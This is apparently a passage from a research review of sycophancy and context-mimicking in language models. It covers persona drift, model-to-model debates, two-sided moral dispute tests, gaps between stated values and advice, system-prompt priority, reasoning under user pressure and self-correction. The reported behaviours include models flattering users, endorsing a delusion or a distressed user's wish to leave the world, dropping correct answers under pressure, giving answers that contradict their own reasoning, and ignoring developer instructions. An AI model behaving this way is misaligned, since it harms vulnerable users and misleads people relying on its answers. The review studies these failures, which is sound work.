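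The evidence for long conversations is thinner because it comes from a few replayed examples. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was developing a new kind of mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user "a pioneer", but gave cautious answers to the same messages when capping was applied. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version treated the conversation as a crisis and encouraged contact with other people.

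These valuable improvements don't show that capping makes a model more principled. None of the tests checked whether a capped model still accepts a good correction. The axis also measures distance from the Assistant rather than harm. Playing an angel takes a model about as far from the Assistant as playing a demon, although the demon produces more harmful replies. The three models were not frontier models and did not use extended reasoning. Fifteen turns is short for some current uses. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift, uses a session of 1,242 turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

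### When both speakers are models

When two models talk to each other, each can respond to the other's habits, with no person to interrupt them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They compared debates between two copies of the same model with debates between different models. To track the conversations, they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style.

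When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved toward a region typical of that model, which the researchers call an attractor, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when the two copies had no assigned sides, so the debate format alone doesn't explain it.

Different models usually drew each other away from these regions. Across 17 pairings, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than their usual endpoints. The range was wide, from 68.0% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping measured each model's share of the movement with a pull score:

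pull = movement toward the partner's usual endpoint ÷ distance between the two usual endpoints

A score of 0 means the model ended no nearer to its partner's endpoint than usual, and 1 means it moved all the way there. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average score, 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.266.

These scores probably overstate the partner's influence. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end at an unusual position, its next debate will tend to end at a more typical one, whoever the partner is, and the formula can count that shift as pull. The difference between Haiku and nano is therefore more informative than either score alone.

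Some of the movement was in the models' manner. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners flatter more. A partner's flattery is no reason to flatter in return, so this is context-mimicking.

The effect on positions varied by model. After every turn, the researchers asked each model to rate its stance on a five-point scale. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were assigned, although GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong stance throughout. The embeddings of its supporting and opposing replies became similar, but the stances it reported remained different.

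## Do models hold to the principles they state when the framing changes?

A question about whether somebody treated a friend unfairly often has no right answer to mark a model's reply against. Researchers can still run the invariance test by asking the model for a principle, or giving it one, and checking whether its verdict stays the same when they change only details that don't matter under that principle.

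The principle can come from the model's own answer when someone asks about its values, from a system prompt written by a company that builds a product on the model, or from a document the model's developer has published, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec.

### One dispute, told by each side

A model that judges disputes by a settled principle should reach the same verdict whichever party is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,591 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had sided with the poster in every dispute. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view, then gave both versions to 11 models, which could answer only "YTA" (you are at fault) or "NTA" (you are not).

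On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, 65% for DeepSeek-V3 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the range shows that chat models can differ widely in how often they side with both parties.

As with flip rates, a low score can mislead, because a model that blamed everyone who asked would get a perfect 0%.

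### Which pairs of answers contradict each other?

In one dispute, a daughter refused to help her mother after the mother told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say "You know nothing, you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. Gemini blamed only the mother, while GPT-4o blamed neither.

Whether GPT-4o contradicted itself depends on what "NTA" means. Forum readers can also vote that everyone is at fault or that no one is, so an "NTA" vote there implies that the other person is to blame. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses the label in this sense. With all four verdicts available, the pairs can be interpreted as follows.

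| Answer to the daughter | Answer to the mother | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Your mother is at fault | You are at fault | Yes, both blame the mother |
| Your mother is at fault | Your daughter is at fault | No, each answer clears the person the other one blames |
| Only you are at fault | Only you are at fault | No, for the same reason |
| You are both at fault | You are both at fault | Yes |
| No one is at fault | No one is at fault | Yes |
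| No one is at fault | You are at fault | No, the mother can't be both cleared and blamed |
| Your hurt is understandable | Your frustration is understandable | Yes, neither answer is a verdict |

*ELEPHANT* removed two of the four verdicts. A model that thought no one was at fault would have had to answer "NTA" to both women, and the benchmark would have counted this as siding with whoever asked. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the usual argument for the test, that favouring both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. This argument holds for the second row of the table but not for the fifth. However, the forum's readers had voted for one side in every original dispute, so few of these disputes should be real cases of no fault.

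The two women also ask about different acts. A model could consistently answer that the daughter was free to refuse and that the mother's remark was a forgivable outburst. But if it justifies the daughter's refusal by calling the remark cruel, it contradicts itself when it tells the mother the remark was fine. Researchers would have to compare the model's reasons as well as its verdicts to catch this.

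A model can sympathise with both sides of a dispute without contradicting itself. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) builds this into its scoring instructions. If a user asks whether it would be wrong to cancel a trip, "you were not wrong to feel disappointed" doesn't count as telling them that cancelling is acceptable, because it addresses the feeling and not the act. Cheng and colleagues also scored full replies, and found that models validated both parties in 60% of disputes and accepted both parties' framing in 76%. These figures are higher than 48% but are weaker evidence about whether models hold to a principle. *FIGS* (2026) criticises such reply-level scores for counting warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be cold enough to pass all three of *ELEPHANT*'s reply-level scores mostly failed *FIGS*'s measure of appropriate validation.

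### Is the model siding with the user or with the story?

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues casts some doubt on their own term for the behaviour, "moral sycophancy", which suggests that the model favours the user. When they rewrote the posts in the third person, so that neither party was the user, the rates barely changed. GPT-4o cleared both parties in 35% of disputes instead of 40%, and Llama-3.3-70B in 68% instead of 67%. If the models were mainly deferring to the user, the rates should have fallen much further. It seems more likely that they were accepting whichever account they read.

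Accepting an account can be reasonable, because two accounts of one quarrel rarely contain the same facts. If the daughter mentioned the insult but not her own shouting, and the mother mentioned the shouting but not the insult, a careful judge could reach a different verdict on each account without changing principles. The automatic rewriting makes this problem worse. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project that provided a check the benchmark needed, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate was still substantial.

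Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to change how each story was told while keeping the facts fixed. They took 2,939 posts from the same forum and had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba judge several versions of each. The table shows how often a verdict changed. For comparison, verdicts changed about 8.3% of the time when the models judged an unchanged post again.

| Change to the post or the instructions | Verdicts changed |
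|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different place or time of day | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Free-form reply instead of a fixed list of verdicts | 55.0% |

The first row is good evidence of stability, since trivial edits made no more difference than chance. The researchers attribute the larger changes in the third and fourth rows to narrative perspective, but the original posts were already in the first person, so the perspective did not change in the third row. Most of the effect probably comes from dropping the forum's language or from the different instructions that went with the new format.

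The added remarks are the most useful part of the study for separating framing from evidence. A model that blames the narrator more after reading "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" may be judging well, because the remark adds a fact about the narrator. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds no facts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A sycophantic model would have blamed the narrator less, but these models still failed the invariance test because they treated a narrator's confidence as a sign of guilt.

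The last row matters most for ordinary users, who don't ask for a verdict from a fixed list. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when choosing from the list, but in only 9.2% when replying freely. They gave no verdict in 21.0% of the free-form replies. A second model had to sort these replies into verdicts, and human annotators agreed on the exact category only about two thirds of the time, so the 55% is partly measurement error. The annotators agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. So a model that can identify who is at fault when asked for a label may not mention it when writing advice.

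### Stated values and the advice that follows

In the tests above, researchers infer that some principle must be missing. They can also ask a model for its principles before testing whether it follows them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, gave models everyday dilemmas and a list of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. For each dilemma, the model marked whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each value. In a separate task, the model wrote the advice, and a judge model rated it on the same scale.

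The four models tested scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on a measure where perfect agreement scores 1 and random labels score about 0.30. When the models had to reason through four steps before writing the advice, agreement fell in three of them and rose slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

These scores sound damning, but a second measure in the same study suggests a milder reading. Code "encourage" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "discourage" as −1. The distance between stated and expressed values is then:

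distance = sum of |stated − expressed| over the ten values ÷ 20

For GPT-4o the distance was 0.1685, or about 3.4 steps in total. Three or four of the ten values moving from "encourage" to "neutral" would produce a gap of about that size. The method counts a value as neutral when the advice doesn't mention it, and a few paragraphs of advice about a family quarrel can hardly promote every value that the model endorsed. Much of the gap could therefore be omission, and the model breaks a principle only when its advice goes against a value it stated.

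The stated values themselves were steady, as GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 92% consistent when Rakshit and colleagues reworded the question. So the weak point is the step from values to advice, which people also have trouble with. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models and 47 people answered a questionnaire about their values, then made choices in concrete scenarios. The average correlation between answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Similarly, Geng, Chen and colleagues found that stated beliefs and actions changed by different amounts in long conversations.

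The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They then ranked the values again by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas and measured the correlation between the two rankings. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a winner in every abstract comparison, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "equal" or "depends" and the researchers dropped those answers.

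A model forced to say that truthfulness beats privacy may not hold that view, in which case a later choice that conflicts with it would not violate a principle the model held. But when models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, many did so so often that too few firm choices were left to rank, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking as a system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. This is close to the ideal test, since the model has stated the principle and can see it while it decides. The rankings agreed no better overall, and for the Claude models they agreed less. The models may not have ignored their principles, though, because a ranking of 16 values leaves out how much of each value is at stake. Someone who puts truthfulness above privacy can still keep a friend's medical history secret when that only requires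 an evasive answer at a party. A fairer test would use principles specific enough to settle the case, such as "don't reveal a person's health information without their consent".

### Instructions that should outrank the user

System prompts can contain principles of that kind, and software can check whether a model follows some of them. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec gave a developer's instructions precedence over a user's when the two conflicted. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models followed this rule, using 1,200 conflicts over things like length, language and capital letters. In one, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five.

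The models obeyed 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given only one of the two rules. When given both, they followed only the system prompt's rule in an average of 9.6% (Qwen) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. GPT-4o did so in 40.8% of replies on average, and in 63.8% in its best condition, where the prompt was short and stressed that the model must always follow the rule.

Deference to users explains only part of this. Some replies satisfied neither rule, and the models also preferred some rules to others, such as one language over another, regardless of which rule had priority. A user's request for a short answer is normally a good reason to be brief, so a model that grants it has responded to a good reason but failed to give it the right priority. Noticing the conflict sometimes helped. When the system prompt contained only the rule, GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of replies. In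 those replies it almost never followed the user's rule alone, although about half the time it satisfied neither rule. These models are about two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Models can also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, even without any conflict. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) simulated users who add, change and withdraw formatting rules, ask about something else and then return to the task. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Part of the decline may come from having more rules to satisfy at once, since conversations opened with one or two and later had up to three. The model also kept applying withdrawn rules in about 11% of the cases where the researchers could detect this.

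One proposed remedy was to have the model write down the current rules before each answer. Without training, its list was exactly right 0.3% of the time, and the share of rules the model satisfied fell from 79% to 59%. Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list, using its own successful outputs as examples. The table compares the versions on new conversations with familiar types of rule.

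| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Current rules satisfied | Withdrawn rules still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.5% | 11.0% |
| Trained to keep a list of rules | 93.7% | 25.8% |
| Also trained on pairs of good and bad replies | 90.4% | 4.2% |

The second version wrote a correct list, including the withdrawn rules, in 92% of turns, but it then applied the withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. So the model had learned to represent which rules were in force, but it followed every rule in the conversation more closely, valid or not. It learned to treat valid and withdrawn rules differently in its replies only in the last stage, where the rejected replies obeyed withdrawn rules.

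Another result from the same study looks much more like context-mimicking. The researchers gave the untrained model a correct list of the rules, with the withdrawn ones under a heading that included an instruction not to follow them. On a harder set of conversations, this raised the rate at which the model applied withdrawn rules from 13% to 38%, while a list of only the current rules left the rate at about 15%. Naming a rule made the model more likely to act on it, even with an explicit instruction not to. The study covers two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and rules about format, and larger models may do much better.

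### Principles that developers publish

Formatting rules are easy to check but trivial. Developers' published principles also cover honesty, harm and respect for users. The largest study of how such values appear in practice is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). It started with 700,000 conversations with Claude, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from one week of February 2025, and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than just facts. Claude models then labelled the values that the user and Claude each expressed, and how Claude responded to the user's values.

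Claude had user values to respond to in 64.3% of these conversations. The published percentages are shares of all the conversations, so the last column shows them as shares of that 64.3%.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share of those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or mild support | 42.7% | 66% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
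| Mild or strong resistance | 5.4% | 8% |

Reframing means Claude accepts the user's concern but suggests another way to see it. It was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was most typical of requests for harmful or unethical content, where users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and Claude answered with "ethical boundaries" or "harm prevention". Each conversation received a single label, so the study can't show whether Claude kept refusing when the user asked again.

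Huang and colleagues also measured mirroring, which they define as the same value appearing on both sides of a conversation. It occurred in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user displayed a value, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. The last figure is low almost by definition, since strong resistance means refusing the request or promoting opposing values. The 20.1% is harder to interpret because it includes two kinds of mirroring. If someone asks for a clear cover letter and Claude tries to write clearly, both sides express "clarity", but Claude has only done what they asked. It would be context-mimicking if someone said that loyalty matters more than honesty and Claude then judged their lie by loyalty. The researchers leave open whether mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic.

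Researchers conclude that Claude's values broadly match the "helpful, honest, harmless" framework that guides its training. The match is real but easy to achieve, because those three words cover almost anything a polite assistant might value, from "accessibility" to "child safety". To find a violation, researchers need cases where the published principles conflict or give a definite answer.

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built scenarios that force a trade-off between values. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, these scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and models trained on the same specification often chose differently. Strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of a problem in the specification. A model that changes its answer with the framing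 in such a case may have no principle to hold to, because its developer never decided which value should take priority.

The two-sided test would be much more informative on cases that a specification settles. Researchers could take a rule that leaves little room for interpretation, write both parties' accounts by hand so that each contains the same facts, and let the model answer that both parties are at fault or that neither is. If the model still cleared whoever was asking, neither missing details nor an ambiguous rule could explain the result.

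## Does reasoning before answering protect against the user's cue?

Developers train reasoning models to write long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is usually separate from the reply. Ordinary chat models write a shorter chain of thought when prompted to think step by step.

A model that answers immediately has only the question and the user's guess to work from. When it reasons first, each step it writes becomes part of the context, so attention heads can draw on those steps as well as on the guess. The model can also check its work as it writes, for example by redoing a sum or trying a second method.

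If the answer has to follow from the steps, reasoning first should make the model less likely to choose an option the steps don't support. But the user's guess is also in the context while the model writes the steps, so the model could end up arguing for that guess. Turpin and colleagues' finding that explanations rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them fits this second prediction.

### Fewer cued answers, with exceptions

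In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on six models. About half of their roughly 6,000 questions were objective, such as maths problems. The others were subjective choices between two options, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. The cue was either the user's guess or a remark that a Stanford professor had suggested an option, and it never named the correct answer. Each model answered immediately in one run and after step-by-step reasoning in another.

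The table covers objective questions that the model originally answered correctly. It shows how often the model switched to the cued option.

| Model | User's guess, immediate answer | User's guess, after reasoning | Professor, immediate answer | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
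| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced harmful cue following in five of the six models and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models are now old, and only o3-mini was trained as a reasoning model. It reasons before every answer regardless of the prompt, so even its "immediate" answers follow some reasoning.

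A lower rate of sycophancy also doesn't mean the models kept their correct answers. Across all the questions, Llama chose neither its original answer nor the cued one about 4% of the time when it answered immediately, but 31% to 37% of the time after reasoning. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of independent reasoning, but some of these answers may be mistakes, which a measure of sycophancy doesn't count.

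Reasoning was a less reliable protection on subjective questions. On 615 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's opinion after reasoning but not when it answered immediately, while the reverse happened on only 7. Reasoning also hurt GPT-3.5 and Gemma on more questions than it helped, but it helped Qwen on 624 questions and hurt it on 86. Moral dilemmas have respectable arguments on both sides, so a model that writes out arguments can usually find some for the user's choice.

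### What the reasoning looks like when it fails

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the three small open models' reasoning when it ended in the cued answer. On objective questions, the most common fault was inconsistency: the reasoning supported another answer, or none, and then the model suddenly gave the cued one. Less often, the model miscalculated or invented a fact. On subjective questions, the reasoning was mostly one-sided. In one dilemma, a novelist feels guilty because he enjoys writing torture scenes that his story needs. The user thought the novelist should stop, and Qwen listed five considerations and presented all five as reasons against the scenes.

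A reader would struggle to spot such reasoning by its style, because its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment were nearly the same with and without a cue. The evidence doesn't establish that the faulty arguments are deceptive, as Feng and colleagues call them. They classified faults only where the model had followed the cue, so we don't know how many of the same errors it would have made without the cue.

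When reasoning did correct a cued answer, the models usually did not address the cue in their reasoning. They were more likely to openly reject a cue from the professor than one from the user. So reasoning seems to protect a model mainly by keeping it working on the question, rather than by making it judge whether the cue deserves any weight.

### How the tendency changes during the reasoning

To see when a model turns toward the cued answer, Feng and colleagues cut its reasoning into ten equal parts. After each part, they added the words that introduce the final answer and measured:

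ΔL = logit of the original answer − logit of the cued answer

A positive value means the model would give its original answer if it had to stop there. The logits at each layer come from the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer.

ΔL started negative and rose when reasoning corrected the answer, and started positive and fell when reasoning introduced the cued answer. When the model followed the cue both with and without reasoning, its preference for the cued answer grew as it reasoned. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed when the model reads the prompt.

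That conclusion is reasonable, but the curves support it less than they seem to. The researchers sorted the cases by the model's immediate answer and its answer after reasoning, which largely determines where each curve starts and ends. The curves are also averages, so a gradual slope could come from sudden changes at different points in different cases.

### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

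Sound reasoning protects a model against the user's cue only if the answer follows from it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this with conversations in which the user challenged the model eight times, repeating the question each time. The challenges came in random order and included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to what most people think and two remarks that named a wrong answer.

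In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered (C), that tonsillar tissue is commonly found between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked "Are you sure?", its reasoning went through the options and again concluded (C), but its reply gave (D). Li and colleagues call this "unfaithful capitulation" and contrast it with "faithful collapse", in which the reasoning and the answer both become wrong.

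To measure this, they took the first time a model abandoned each correct answer. A judge model read only the reasoning and named the option that the reasoning reached. The table shows how often that option was still correct, with the number of abandoned answers in brackets.

| Model | General knowledge | MMLU-Pro, a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking on | 51% (67) | 50% (40) |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking off | 13% (179) | 15% (82) |
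| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% (14) | 53% (17) |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning within its reply | 19% (21) | 22% (9) |

Only the Qwen figures rest on enough cases to be reliable. Li and colleagues infer that unfaithful capitulation depends on having a separate reasoning text, and that turning on thinking causes it. Part of the difference between thinking on and off may come from how capitulation is measured, since a model with thinking off has no separate text in which the correct conclusion could remain. The inconsistency that Feng and colleagues often found is also very similar to unfaithful capitulation, and it occurred in models that reasoned within their replies.

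Thinking also made Qwen much harder to sway, cutting the share of general-knowledge answers it abandoned from 30.1% to 12.0%. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table suggests that unfaithful capitulation rose from about 4% to 6% of answers, while all other reversals fell from about 26% to 6%. Unfaithful capitulation therefore grew to half of all reversals mainly because the other reversals became much rarer.

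Li and colleagues also checked which answer the model favoured just before it gave one. In 84% of the 80 unfaithful capitulations they examined, the correct letter was the most likely next token, with an average probability of 0.82. They conclude that something overrides the answer as the model writes its reply, and suspect attention to the user's suggested letter, because the problem was most common after challenges that named one. Chance could explain some of these cases. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will pick something other than a letter with a probability of 0.82 18% of the time, and the researchers examined only cases where it had not picked the correct letter.

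When the model's answer disagreed with its reasoning, Li and colleagues tried having it answer again in line with the reasoning, but this made its answers worse overall. On the general-knowledge questions, it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 56% of those cases and corrected a wrong one in 13%. They attribute this to the reasoning text, which under pressure from the user contains the user's option as well as the correct one. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning is sometimes wrong when the answer is right, so following it makes the answer wrong. Such cases don't seem rare, since the sample for the probability test included 197 of them.

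### Reasoning that bends along with the answer

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) found almost no unfaithful capitulation in five models that read images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2. The models read clock faces, judged pathology images, solved maths problems with figures and answered questions about people in photographs. The user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, either with the question or after the model had answered correctly.

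A panel of judge models labelled the reasoning and the answer separately. When the question included the user's wrong answer, the reasoning and the final answer both followed it in 15.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.8% for Mistral Small 4, with the other models in between. No model reasoned soundly and then gave the user's wrong answer in more than 0.5% of its cases, or about 3% of the cases in which it adopted the user's claim. By contrast, the reasoning was still correct in half of Qwen3-32B's reversals.

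The two studies used different definitions, which may account for some of the gap. In Li and colleagues' study, the judge saw only the reasoning and named the option that the reasoning reached. In Islam and colleagues' study, the judges also saw the answer, and they counted reasoning as sycophantic if it made concessions to the user's claim. Reasoning that made such concessions before reaching the right option could therefore count as correct in Li and colleagues' study but sycophantic in Islam and colleagues' study.

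Islam and colleagues then tested whether the distorted reasoning was causing the wrong answers. They took the questions on which a model had adopted the user's claim under all five kinds of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had generated without pressure. The user's claim stayed in the prompt, and the model generated only a new answer. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers on the maths problems but only 31.4% on the pathology images.

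So the maths answers mostly followed the reasoning. On the pathology images, the models usually gave the user's wrong answer directly after correct reasoning, as in unfaithful capitulation, except that the researchers had supplied the reasoning. A maths answer is the last step of a derivation, so correct reasoning leaves little room for a different answer. Li and colleagues' results on school maths fit this explanation, because the reasoning was still correct in only 32% of Qwen's 25 reversals, their lowest figure with thinking on. A yes-or-no judgement about a tissue sample depends less on written steps, so a user's assertion can more easily replace it.

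### How context shortens the checking

These experiments all put pressure on the model, but *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) shows that context can weaken reasoning without suggesting any answer. It tested five reasoning models on 400 olympiad maths problems under four conditions. The problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, as the second turn of a conversation that began with a different problem, or alongside another problem in the same prompt. The table shows accuracy, followed by the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

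| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | One of two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% / 28,771 | 67.8% / 16,415 | 67.0% / 17,404 | 62.4% / 20,165 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% / 9,240 | 67.0% / 6,252 | 71.0% / 7,530 | 52.8% / 5,635 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% / 24,180 | 64.0% / 11,876 | 69.3% / 19,831 | 64.0% / 17,408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% / 23,090 | 80.3% / 19,879 | 82.5% / 21,693 | 67.0% / 13,653 |
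| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% / 29,615 | 70.8% / 23,380 | 72.8% / 30,421 | 65.0% / 19,630 |

The reasoning was shorter in every case except Kimi's second turn. The largest cut, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered a separate set of graduate-level science questions as the second turn of a conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so some of the missing reasoning was unnecessary. Among 30 olympiad problems examined more closely, most of the harm from the Shakespeare text occurred on those of medium and high difficulty.

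Most of the shortening came after the model had found an answer. On easier maths problems, the Shakespeare text made Qwen3-32B reach its first candidate answer 12% sooner and cut the reasoning after that point, where a model would normally check its work, by 36%.

The shorter reasoning might have needed fewer checks, so Rodionov and colleagues held the reasoning fixed and changed only the context. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. With the irrelevant text, the model also used fewer words that often introduce a check, such as "wait" and "alternatively", and reported higher confidence in the same unfinished reasoning.

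Rodionov and colleagues tested whether an extra check would undo the harm. They added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the olympiad reasoning written after the Shakespeare text, then let the model continue with or without that text in the prompt.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare text, no extra check | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare text kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
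| Extra check, Shakespeare text removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

The extra check helped only slightly while the irrelevant text remained. Removing the text made the same instruction more effective. Gemma then nearly recovered its original accuracy, but Qwen didn't. One percentage point is four problems, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

Training a model to reason at full length didn't solve the problem either. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on examples padded with irrelevant text. On easier maths problems placed after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, fine-tuning increased the length of its reasoning from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, close to its length on the problems alone. Accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with 96.1% when the problems appeared alone.

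### Is a missing check the cause of mimicking?

Reasoning reduced harmful cue following in most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested, as we would expect if models follow the cue because they don't check their answers. But whether a model checks may depend on the conversation as much as on the model. The same model can check an answer carefully when a problem appears alone and skip the check later in a long chat.

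The link to mimicking is still an inference, because the Shakespeare text doesn't recommend an answer. Islam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how often it followed the user's cue, though harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Researchers could test the link by placing the same wrong guess after different amounts of unrelated conversation, then counting the checks and the cued answers. If irrelevant text increases mimicking by suppressing checks, cued answers should become more common as checks become rarer, and forcing a check should reverse part of the increase.

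Even when a model does check, it can go wrong in two ways. The user's claim may influence the check, as seems to have happened with the image-reading models, or the model may reach the right conclusion and then give a different answer, as Qwen3-32B did. More checking could help with the first problem if the model approached the question afresh, but it would do little for the second.

These experiments also can't show whether reasoning makes a model selective, because all their cues were wrong. The pushback experiments that also counted corrections are better evidence. They suggest that reasoning can make a model selective, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic and for small models with room to reason.

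## Does it help when a model reviews its own answer, once or repeatedly?

A model can also check its work after it has answered, usually by criticising its answer and then revising it. It can repeat these two steps many times. Researchers call this process intrinsic self-correction when the same model does every step without tools, correct labels or outside feedback.

Repeated self-review became popular in 2023 with *Self-Refine*, in which Madaan and colleagues had one model write, criticise and improve its own text over several rounds. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. Some of the gains in earlier work had depended on information about the correct answer, which a model wouldn't have in ordinary use.

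### Where a second look helps

Newer models do benefit from reviewing their answers, but how much depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions from six benchmarks and then review each answer once. No user suggested an answer, so the results measure how well models find their own mistakes without a cue.

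The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles. In these, the model is given conditions like "A or B" and "not A or C", and must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Reviewing removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

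Reviews were less reliable on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 74% |
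| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 31.9% | 24% | 14% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |

In the last row, Haiku's accuracy rose slightly even though it changed about three quarters of its right answers. The score rose only because Haiku had so few right answers to lose. If the questions had five options each, random guessing would have scored 20%, so even careless changes could have improved on 11%.

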